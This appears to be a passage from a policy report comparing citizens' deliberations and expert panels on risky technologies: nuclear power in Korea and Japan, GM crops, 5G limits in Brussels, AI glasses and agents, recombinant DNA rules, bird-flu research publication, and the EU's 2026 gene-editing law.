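*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) examined what participants considered important. During the three-day forum, the number of undecided people fell from about 130 to about 13. Yet of the six considerations in the survey, only the effect on industry changed significantly in importance. People who cared more about a stable electricity supply and its cost tended to favor finishing the reactors, while those who cared more about safety and the environment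 tended to favor canceling them. This fits Chung's finding that people judged by their existing values. The authors work at a graduate school linked to South Korea's national power company, whose subsidiary was building the reactors.

According to the committee, support for finishing the reactors rose most among people in their twenties and thirties, who had been the least supportive at first. The same learning process can apparently narrow the differences between generations while widening those between political camps.

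*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) found that participants who considered the Korean deliberation fair changed their opinions more. Seeing the process as fair may have made them more open, but people who found the other side persuasive may also have been more inclined to call the process fair.

### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The following year, Japan's government offered the public three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20% to 25%. The share in 2010 had been 26%, according to The Japan Times.

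The 285 participants met in Tokyo on August 4 and 5, 2012, only about a week after receiving a 46-page booklet. They rated each option from 0 to 10, and the executive committee counted a person's highest-rated option as their choice if its rating was above 5. The committee classified ties separately.

| | July phone survey | On arrival | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: no nuclear power | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
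| Choice: 15% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Choice: 20% to 25% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Tie, or no option rated above 5 | 37.6% | 27.4% | 24.9% |
| Rated "no nuclear power" above 5 | 60.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |

Reports of the poll can give very different impressions of how much opinion changed, depending on the period they cover. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* puts the rise in support for zero nuclear power at 14 points, but that covers the whole period from July, and only 5.6 of those points came during the meeting.

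When opinion changed depends on how it is measured. Judging by participants' top choice, more of the change happened before the meeting, while they were reading the booklet and following the news. But the share who rated the zero option above 5 barely changed in those weeks and rose by 7 percentage points during the meeting. So before the meeting, many people seem to have stopped rating several options equally, without the zero option becoming more popular overall.

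As in South Korea, part of the rise came from people who had no clear preference at first. But in Japan, the zero option's share also grew among people with a single favorite option, from 52% in July to 57% on arrival and 62% at the end. The comparable figure in South Korea rose by only about 2 points.

It is less clear that technical understanding caused the change. Japanese participants learned less than the Koreans, or at least found the survey questions harder. The share who knew how much of Japan's electricity had come from nuclear power before the accident rose from 48% to 61%, and the share who knew about the country's dependence on imported energy rose from 28% to 43% during the meeting. However, the committee found no relationship between how much of the booklet people read and which option they chose.

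The committee's survey question closest to a risk judgment asked participants to place themselves between the view that nuclear power's safety is difficult to ensure, so Japan should not use it, and the view that its safety can be ensured, so Japan should continue using it. The share leaning toward the first view was 57% in July, 55% on arrival and 60% at the end. Most participants had therefore judged nuclear power too dangerous before they studied it, and studying it did little to change that judgment.

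Women moved further than men toward the zero option. From July to the end, the share choosing it rose from 38% to 60% among women and from 30% to 40% among men. Here again, average support rose while a gap widened, although the sample included only 94 women, so chance may account for some of the widening. If the proportion of women at the meeting had matched the phone survey, support for abolishing nuclear power would have been about 50% instead of 46.7%.

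### Distrust of specialists

Participants in Japan had little trust in most of the sources they rated. At the end of the poll, they rated information from power companies at 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, from the government at 2.5 and from nuclear specialists at 4.1. Only nonprofit groups scored above the midpoint, at 5.3. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) calls this "anomie", meaning that the public could find no reliable authority and did not trust even the specialists.

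That is a little too strong, since participants trusted specialists far more than power companies. At the end, about 21% rated the specialists' information above the midpoint. The share was 48% among people who chose the 15% option, 14% among those who chose zero, and 22% among those who wanted the most nuclear power. These groups are small (only 44 people chose 15%), but the pattern suggests trusting specialists did not simply make people favor nuclear power. The experts on the panels disagreed with each other, so a participant who trusted them had reason to choose the middle option.

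Participants still had little trust in nuclear specialists and power companies after two days with experts. The average rating for specialists was 4.1 in July, 3.8 on arrival and 4.1 at the end, while ratings for power companies fell slightly. As with the distrusted report in the reactor example, reassuring information from these sources should change a risk estimate very little.

### Why the results differ

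The Fukushima accident happened only 17 months before Japan's poll, but it did not make the Japanese care more about safety than the Koreans. Both groups rated the importance of safety close to the maximum, with Koreans averaging 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the Japanese 9.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The accident more plausibly affected whether people believed that anyone could make reactors safe. Most Japanese participants already doubted this in July, so the accident explains why support for abolition started high better than it explains why support kept rising.

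Explaining the result by distrust has the same weakness, because average trust barely changed between the surveys. Distrust may still have kept Japanese participants from being reassured by what they heard. But South Korea's nuclear industry had also lost public trust, partly because of a scandal over the quality of reactor parts. The two polls do not provide comparable figures on how much trust differed between the countries.

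Money already spent on the Korean reactors gave participants a sensible reason to support finishing them, even if they wanted less nuclear power. Suppose a reactor project would cost $5 billion and produce $4 billion in benefits. Nobody should start it, but once builders have spent $1.4 billion they can't recover, finishing costs only another $3.6 billion, which is less than the benefits. Some participants may instead have committed the sunk-cost fallacy, and we can't tell from the final vote how many did.

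The polls also asked different questions. Koreans decided what to do about two particular reactors, while the Japanese chose a national target 18 years ahead. The long-term question was more alike in the two countries, and on it both samples moved toward less nuclear power. A Japanese survey reported in November 2011 also offered an option close to the Korean outcome. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* reports that 57% in that survey wanted existing plants to keep operating but no new ones, and warns that the wording and the available answers can change results greatly.

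The difference in questions, including the money already spent, therefore seems to explain much of the contrast, but it cannot explain all of it, because the polls differed in other ways. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, notes that Japan's participants were far less representative of the population, interested parties played no part in its poll, and its government was much less committed to the result. Koreans knew the president had promised to follow their decision, which may have made them think harder about the cost of canceling.

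### Nuclear questions in other deliberations

Deliberation does not usually make people more hostile to nuclear power. Support for a new generation of nuclear plants rose in America in One Room, a 2021 deliberative poll of nearly 1,000 Americans on climate and energy. This poll had a control group, so it is better evidence that taking part changed opinions than the Asian polls are. But the participants were discussing how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, where nuclear power has a clear advantage over coal. In the Japanese poll, the share of participants who gave preventing global warming the highest possible importance fell from 33% to 21%.

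In 2020, South Korea consulted residents near the Wolseong nuclear plant about building more storage for its used fuel. In the final result, 81.4% were in favor, the reporter Moon Chaeseok wrote in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*. Without the extra storage, three of the plant's reactors faced a shutdown by 2022. Residents were therefore weighing the risk of storing more waste against the loss of a local employer, so the result is only weak evidence of whether they would have welcomed a new plant.

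### What the governments did

Japan's poll surprised officials who were determined to keep nuclear power. They had expected most of the public to agree with them despite the accident, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*, a newspaper analysis from August 2012. The government had also received more than 89,000 written comments, nearly 90% favoring a phaseout. White argues that the deliberative poll carried particular weight because its participants were not self-selected campaigners. A review panel concluded that at least half of citizens wanted a society that does not depend on nuclear power.

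In September 2012, the Japanese government announced a strategy to reach zero nuclear power in the 2030s, up to nine years later than the zero-nuclear option in the poll. The strategy ruled out new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. After businesses objected, the cabinet resolved only to take the strategy into account, without adopting its text. The governing party lost the election that December, and its successor abandoned the goal. In 2015, Japan set a target of generating 20% to 22% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2030, which falls within the range that only 13% of the poll's participants had chosen.

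President Moon followed both parts of the Korean result, announcing in October 2017 that work on the two reactors would resume and that the government would not build any more. The builder estimated that the three-month pause had cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. Less than five years later, Yoon Suk-yeol, who won the presidency in 2022, reversed the phaseout and revived plans for two other reactors that Moon had shelved. By then, builders had nearly finished Shin-Kori 5 and 6.

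## Citizens' panels on gene technology, 5G and AI, and how officials respond

Most citizens' panels are much smaller than the Korean and Japanese polls. Between a dozen and a few dozen lay people study a technology, question experts and write recommendations together. Organizers rarely measure members' opinions as carefully as a deliberative poll does, so it is harder to tell how their risk judgments changed. But members can propose their own rules, which shows what people ask for after studying a technology. In Brussels, elected politicians joined the panel, so officials and citizens heard the same experts.

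### Britain's debate on GM crops

In the summer of 2003, the British government held a public debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. According to the New Statesman (2003), the debate cost £500,000 and its steering group included supporters, opponents and agnostics. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form. The Open University gives estimates of 400 to 700 meetings and about 37,000 forms.

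GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54% of those who filled in the forms said GM crops should never be grown in the UK. Another 18% would accept the crops only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 13% wanted more research first. Only 2% would accept them in any circumstances.

People who already have strong views are more likely to attend a meeting about GM crops, so the organizers also recruited ten "narrow but deep" groups, leaving out anyone who knew a lot about the controversy or had taken part in it. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate, and members could look into the subject in between.

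The recruits became more worried. The more they chose to find out, the more convinced they became that nobody knew enough about long-term health effects, according to the official findings, which the campaign site GMWatch reposted in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*. They also became more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine and for developing countries. An article on the findings was headlined *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism*.

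That headline overstates the evidence. The groups had fewer than a hundred members in total and no control group, and GM crops were in the news all summer. Members also chose their own reading. The students in McPhetres's experiment became less worried after learning how the technology works, whereas someone looking up GM food in 2003 would mostly have found the controversy. The members may have learned a lot about the dispute but gained little technical understanding.

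Independent evaluators also thought that the debate overstated opposition. They commissioned a survey from the pollster MORI, which began as the formal debate ended. It found 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favor and 39% undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, said that the survey confirmed widespread concern and a wish for independent regulation, but that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings suggested. A minister who read only the forms would have thought that most of the country wanted a permanent ban, although the survey found more people undecided than opposed.

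In March 2004, the government approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. This matched the results of field trials, in which the maize had been better for wildlife than the conventional crop and the other two had been worse. Ministers could not have learned from the debate which crop to treat differently. The debate may have made them more cautious, but the decision does not show that it changed their view of the danger. The maker of the maize withdrew it within weeks, blaming the conditions.

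### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assessed new technologies, organized more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia. The first was on gene technology. *The Danish consensus conference* describes a model in which 12 to 16 lay people prepare over two weekends and then question experts and politicians at a public conference. The lay people must agree on a final document without a majority vote.

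Richard Sclove, the critic of OTA's approach, wrote in 1996 that the conferences of the late 1980s had led the Danish parliament to leave genetically modified animals out of the first public biotechnology research program. He also thought they had persuaded it to ban food irradiation for everything except dry spices. Both restrictions are narrow, as one would expect if politicians had used a detailed report. But many Danes were already suspicious of gene technology, and parliament might have done the same without the panels.

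*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) draws on a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament and on long interviews. Joss concluded that public participation should support the political process, not replace it. A survey taken afterwards cannot show whether reading a panel's report changed how a member judged the risk. Members may have valued the conferences for revealing which objections voters would raise.

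### A jury on editing embryos

UK law forbids implanting a genetically edited embryo. In September 2022, a citizens' jury of 21 people met for four days near Cambridge to discuss whether the government should ever consider changing that law for serious genetic conditions. Most voted that it should in some circumstances.

All the jurors had experience of a genetic condition, their own or a relative's, so they knew more about the possible benefits than most people and had more to gain. Their vote is therefore a poor guide to how a random sample would vote after four days of study, but it fits the earlier finding that people accept a risk more readily when it brings them a direct benefit. The question covered only serious conditions, so a yes vote did not mean support for choosing a child's height or eye color.

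### The Brussels committee on 5G

Brussels had one of the strictest limits in Europe on radio waves from phone masts, 6 volts per meter. In April 2021, the telecom company Proximus was already offering a basic version of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, in other parts of Belgium, but the limit prevented it from doing so in Brussels, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels’ citizen committee brings city one step closer to 5G rollout*.

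The regional parliament gave the question to a new kind of committee. *Les commissions délibératives bruxelloises*, a study published just before the committee met, describes this kind of committee in detail. The parliament wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over, including foreigners. It then drew 45 people from the volunteers, balancing the group by sex, age, language, education and other characteristics. They sat with the 15 members of the parliament's environment and energy committee.

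Two subject specialists oversaw the information everyone received. Other experts and people with a stake in 5G wrote information sheets to be read in advance. The plan allowed one day for presentations, questions and first discussions, two for debating recommendations and a fourth for drafting and voting. Citizens and politicians debated in small groups behind closed doors.

The committee met between April 29 and June 5, 2021, and backed raising the limit to 14.5 volts per meter. It also proposed an independent body, funded partly by the phone companies, to monitor the radiation's health effects, according to 5GWorldPro's *Toward easing policies on EMF rules in Brussels* (2021).

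*Brussels inches towards easing 5G radiation rules* (2021) described this as more than doubling the limit. That is correct for electric field strength, but the power the waves deliver rises with the square of that strength. The table compares the two limits with the international guideline for one common phone frequency, 900 megahertz.

| | Field strength (volts per meter) | Power compared with the old limit |
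|---|---|---|
| Old Brussels limit | 6 | 1 |
| Committee's proposal | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| International guideline | 41 | 47 |

To judge the proposal, a politician needed to know that power rises with the square of field strength, and how the new limit compared with the guideline. A politician who did not know the first fact would think the change much smaller than it was. But one who knew only that the permitted power would rise almost sixfold might be needlessly alarmed, because the new limit would still allow only about an eighth of the power in the guideline. The guideline itself is set well below the level at which radio waves heat the body enough to harm it.

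It is not clear how the committee's work affected anyone's view of the danger. The rules required the final report to include the votes, a summary of the debates and an evaluation by the participants, but did not require a measure of their risk judgments before and after. Someone could vote for a higher limit because they had stopped worrying about radiation, or because they were just as worried but trusted the new monitoring body to catch any problem.

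The rules did make some disagreements between citizens and politicians visible. Citizens voted first, in secret. Their vote was only advisory because the Belgian constitution does not let randomly chosen citizens exercise public power. The politicians then voted in public. If most citizens supported a proposal and most politicians opposed it or abstained, those politicians had to explain why. The same applied if most citizens opposed a proposal and most politicians did not.

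Even so, different votes would not prove different risk judgments. Two people who both expect no harm from a mast may vote differently if a party leader is watching one of them. The experiments on Danish councilors also give reason to doubt the rule on explanations, since experienced politicians became more biased when they had to justify their answers. In Brussels, politicians could avoid having to explain their votes by voting with the citizens.

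The regional government and the phone companies had already agreed on the proposed limit of 14.5 volts per meter in 2018, but the plan stalled the following year. So the citizens and politicians did not come up with the number themselves, although they might have rejected it.

The parliament had six months to respond to the recommendations and had to give detailed reasons for accepting or rejecting them. In 2023, the region raised the limit to about 14.5 volts per meter outdoors, with a lower limit indoors, and phone companies launched 5G there the same year. The outcome matches the committee's main recommendation, but it also matches the 2018 agreement. The committee may have affected the politics more than the risk assessment, because a health rule is easier to relax after ordinary residents have studied the evidence and supported the change.

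### AI glasses and AI agents

Deliberative polls on AI give better evidence of changes in opinion. In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) brought together 319 Americans online to discuss how people should use glasses with a built-in AI assistant, which Meta sells. The table shows how many agreed with four of the proposals. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and leave out people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer.

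| | Before | After | Before, with an opinion | After, with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users should control when the glasses record | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81% | 87% |
| People should decide for themselves how to use them in public | 59.2% | 67.9% | 66% | 69% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 35% | 40% |
| There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 39% | 24% |

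As in South Korea, some of the apparent change came from undecided people making up their minds. This explains most of the rise in support for letting people decide for themselves, but not the fall in support for having no rules, which is the clearest change in the table. The average rating for government control barely changed, but the share of participants who wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

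The share of participants who thought AI had good effects on their own lives also rose, from 38.2% to 47.2%. Participants were therefore more positive about AI after the event but less willing to leave it unregulated, which is close to what the third hypothesis predicts.

Technical understanding probably did not cause these changes. Participants learned definitions, and the share who could identify a description of "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13.4%. Participants may have changed their minds because they had thought about strangers recording them, which requires no knowledge of how the glasses work.

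The forum had a control group, but the published report shows only that its members were similar to the participants at the start. It doesn't show how their answers changed, so the news could account for some of the difference. Opinion was also changing outside these events. Before a 2023 forum on chatbots began, 49.8% of its American participants were positive about AI's effects on their lives. A smaller share of the 2025 group was positive, even after deliberating.

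The lab ran a second forum that month, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial matters. They became open to such uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were deciding under what conditions a risk was acceptable. They could think an agent quite likely to make a mistake with a bank transfer and still accept using it, because they would see the transfer before it went through.

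In Switzerland, 40 residents of the French-speaking region met for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, legislation on responsible use and labels for work made by humans. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that they also wanted limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. But in a survey before the assembly, 70% of 734 respondents already wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly, so the proposals may reflect what the members thought when they arrived. The members came from the 177 respondents who had volunteered, a group with a smaller share of people on the political right than the full survey.

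These panels measured what citizens thought, not what officials thought after hearing from them. The companies that took part in the two forums were also a more direct audience than any legislature. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one exception, an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With so few Coloradans, a result of 50% among them could be off by about 14 points in either direction, which gives a state legislator little to rely on. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that in May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one based mainly on disclosure.

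Some politicians want to hear from citizens' panels. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended a national citizens' assembly on the subject, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Can organizers steer a panel?

Critics object that whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing material can decide a panel's result. For example, a panel that hears only from phone companies would probably recommend more masts. The concern is reasonable, because people who saw misleading statistics in Ranney and Clark's experiments on climate change shifted their views to match them.

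The choice of question can matter as much as the choice of experts. In Brussels, the parliament's political groups proposed the topic, and the question stated that 5G was coming to Belgium before asking how the committee wanted it introduced in the region. A member who wanted no 5G at all would have had to reject the question. *Les commissions délibératives bruxelloises* adds that politicians' presence could limit the recommendations to what their colleagues would accept. That makes the recommendations more likely to become law, but also gives the politicians a way to influence the citizens.

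Meta had an obvious interest in the forum on AI glasses. An advisory committee provided many of the experts and vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Afterwards, 20% of participants agreed that the online platform, which used AI to moderate the discussions, had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The other answers are only mildly reassuring, because people can notice a pushy moderator more easily than a missing argument. More than half of the participants also used a chatbot, but it answered questions only from the briefing materials, so it could not have filled a gap in them.

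Panels do not always defer to their experts, however. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a Danish consensus conference from May 2003 on using economics to set environmental policy. The lay members pressed the economists to defend the values and methods behind their calculations, which the economists did not do very well. Blok suggests the economists had not thought enough about their own values. GM Nation? also produced a result that was awkward for a government sympathetic to GM crops.

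Panel members also influence each other. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people express in discussion strongly predicts how their group's opinions shift afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but new arguments did not strengthen it. This suggests that members do more than passively absorb the briefing, although their best reasons may have come from it.

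Organizers could measure how much their choice of experts affects the outcome by randomly giving some discussion groups a different set of experts. If the groups still reached similar conclusions, the choice would matter less than critics fear. Organizers could run this test cheaply in online polls with hundreds of participants, but not with a single panel of 15 people.

### Conditions instead of bans

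The Brussels committee, the embryo editing jury and the forum on AI agents all accepted a technology on conditions. So did a lay board that considered DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s. Even in GM Nation?, nearly all the active participants who did not want a permanent ban wanted at least one new condition met before farmers grew the crops. Learning may encourage conditional acceptance, because people need to know how a technology could cause harm before they can propose a specific safeguard.

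The format of these panels also encourages conditional approval. If 14 people must agree on a document and 5 of them want a ban, a conditional approval may be the only text that everyone can sign, even if nobody changed their mind. In Brussels, the question itself favored conditions because it asked how to introduce 5G. Deliberative polls do not require agreement, and in Japan's poll, zero nuclear power was the most popular option. Officials should therefore be careful about concluding that informed citizens generally prefer regulation to bans.

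Conditions also leave officials with technical decisions, such as which illnesses a monitoring body for 5G should track, for how many years, and what increase in those illnesses would justify lowering the limit again.

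## Choosing rules for biotechnology and nuclear power

In the 1970s, biologists had to decide what conditions to set on genetic engineering before anyone had measured its dangers. Their decision and several later ones on biotechnology and nuclear power can test the hypothesis that technical understanding mainly changes which regulatory instrument officials choose. Each test requires knowing what the decision-makers believed beforehand, what technical information reached them, whether their view of the risk changed along with the rule, and what else could explain the change.

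### From a pause to graded containment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often to copy them inside bacteria. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause some experiments with it. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people, and nobody knew how likely that was.

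In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. The Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference recommended that most of the work go ahead under safeguards matched to the estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking |
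| Low | Joining DNA from some bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Low air pressure to keep organisms in, bacteria that survive poorly outside |
| High | Work that could create a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes | None adequate, so researchers should wait |

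The participants had not concluded that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Few if any believed that the method was free from risk, and they expected their first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive". But at the meeting they had realized that biologists could construct bacteria and viruses with little ability to multiply outside a laboratory. They thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" (each is a factor of ten). In the earlier reactor example, an official switched from a ban to a safety standard after learning that a backup cooling system would prevent more accidents. The participants at Asilomar seem to have switched from a pause to containment for a similar reason.

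This supports the third hypothesis, although most of the participants were not officials and many of them wanted to do the experiments. Lawyers at the meeting had also warned them that they could be sued if someone got hurt. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, questioned whether experts could be neutral on the subject. In *Dealing With Experts*, the group argues that experts' predictions of the hazards depended on how optimistic they were about technology. Nobody recorded the participants' private estimates before and after the meeting, so it is hard to say how far this was true.

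The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and prohibited some experiments. The guidelines applied only to research that NIH paid for.

Experts' estimates of the danger fell later. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA researchers put into it. NIH began loosening its guidelines the following year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The rule therefore changed first because of a better safeguard and then because the risk looked smaller. The evidence from 1975 alone supports the third hypothesis, while the following years show convergence.

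### A lay board in Cambridge

While NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard University was planning a laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the question.

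The board's members were local residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. Cambridge Day reports that none had done biology research and that they met twice a week for four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Participants in the Korean and Japanese polls had much less time with witnesses.

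The board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council passed almost all of the board's recommendations 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. Laboratories had to test whether the organisms they made were resistant to common antibiotics and try to detect escaped bacteria in their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative.

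| Type of experiment | Moratorium, July 1976 | Ordinance, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | Allowed | Allowed, with city oversight |
| P3 | Halted | Allowed, but only with specially weakened bacteria |
| More hazardous than that | Halted | Banned |

After lay people studied this frightening technology, the city allowed P3 experiments, but for the most hazardous ones it replaced a temporary halt with a ban that had no end date. People usually remember the case for the approval. Studying the subject seems to have helped the board distinguish between experiments, but it did not make the board more lenient about all of them.

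The board's report suggests that its members were thinking about acceptability as well as probability. They wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. They did not publish estimates from before and after the hearings, so we can't tell how much less likely they thought an accident was by the end.

The shift in the council's vote from 5–4 to 9–0 is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Four members had opposed even a moratorium. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had led the campaign against the research, also voted for the ordinance, but the Crimson called him "irascible in defeat". He may simply have preferred strict rules to none once he had lost.

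The testimony might also have been lopsided. According to Cambridge Day, scientists who favored the research had the more polished argument, though the existing data also supported them. Scientists on both sides praised the board, which suggests it was not just impressed by good speakers. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research, thought the board had done an important job of educating itself and had shown sober judgment.

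### Publishing research on bird flu

The members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) needed less education. They included infectious disease experts, other scientists and lawyers. The board advised the government on research that someone could misuse, and in the fall of 2011 it reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is often fatal in people but rarely spreads between them. Teams led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier had found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

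The board unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full and recommended leaving out the details that would help someone make the virus. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised both papers, it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full. It also voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's methods and data after further revision.

New information about the virus was part of the reason. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. By then, Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. But the six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that his altered viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original. They also doubted that health agencies could use the findings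 soon, because flu monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

The members also heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told the Senate that the briefing left many members with the impression that full publication would not much increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences (Keim, 2012, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). Either impression could have changed a vote, the first by lowering the estimated risk and the second by making a restriction seem more harmful.

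The board's options had also changed. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports that officials had decided it would be too difficult to give the full details only to approved scientists. In effect, this left the board to choose between full publication and none. A member who ranked publishing with details removed first, full publication second and complete secrecy last would have voted to remove the details in 2011 and to publish in full in 2012, without changing any belief about the virus.

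One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He wrote that flu researchers with a stake in the decision had dominated the meeting, and that the security briefing was nearly useless. Amy Patterson of NIH replied that officials had not designed the agenda to produce any particular result. She added that Osterholm had sent no comments on the draft agenda, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

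The reversal is therefore a poor example of experts simply learning that a danger was smaller than they had thought. Keim thought the members who voted for publication were still troubled by the research. The government had also just announced a policy for monitoring such experiments from the start, which reduced the need to rely on publication decisions as a final safeguard. In 2014, the government paused funding for new experiments of this kind.

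### Regulating the product or the process

Suppose a farmer finds a tomato plant with a useful natural mutation, and a laboratory makes the same mutation by gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place. A rule based on the product would treat the two tomatoes alike, while a rule based on the process would require special approval only for the laboratory's tomato.

Since 1986, the US has mostly regulated biotechnology according to the product. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates plants that make their own insecticide because it regulates insecticides. But the US Department of Agriculture has traditionally also considered whether a developer used DNA from a plant pest, which partly concerns the process used to make the product. European Union (EU) laws of 1990 and 2001 cover organisms based on the techniques developers used to make them, although approval still depends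 on an assessment of each product.

Ignorance does not explain this difference well, because European and American regulators read the same journals. In 2010, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, concluded from a decade of research it had funded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants, but the EU kept its process-based law. Europeans had lost trust in food regulators during the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s, and many voters and retailers did not want GM food, regardless of what the Commission's scientists thought.

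The EU has changed its rules for some gene-edited plants. In 2018, its Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer gene-editing techniques fell under the 2001 law. In 2021, the Commission concluded that this law was unsuitable for many of them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted a new law on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules.

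The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In this category, developers may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA at a time, or delete any number, with no more than three such changes in the code for any one protein. They may also insert DNA from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. The total is limited to 20 changes per set of chromosomes, which would allow 40 in a tomato, which has two sets, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

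Once the authorities confirm that a plant meets these criteria, the GM rules no longer apply to it. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under those rules, with some adjustments. The limit of 20 letters is a legal boundary based on the changes that conventional breeding produces, so inserting 21 letters is not necessarily dangerous.

The law only partly makes the shift that EUbusiness describes, from regulating plants by how developers made them to regulating them by their genetic makeup. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, because farmers who misuse such crops can end up with resistant weeds and spray more. This exclusion is based on a concern about the plant's trait, but it still depends on how the plant was made. The law states that these problems can arise whatever the breeding technique, yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance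 does not face the GM rules.

Lawmakers accepted the scientific judgment that category 1 plants are comparable in risk to conventional ones. They kept the existing rules for plants with genes from unrelated species because such genes might carry specific risks. But they also argued that laboratories cannot always tell an edited plant from a conventional one, which is a problem of enforcement rather than danger. A legislator who was still worried about gene editing could vote for the new law for that reason, since an unenforceable rule gives little protection.

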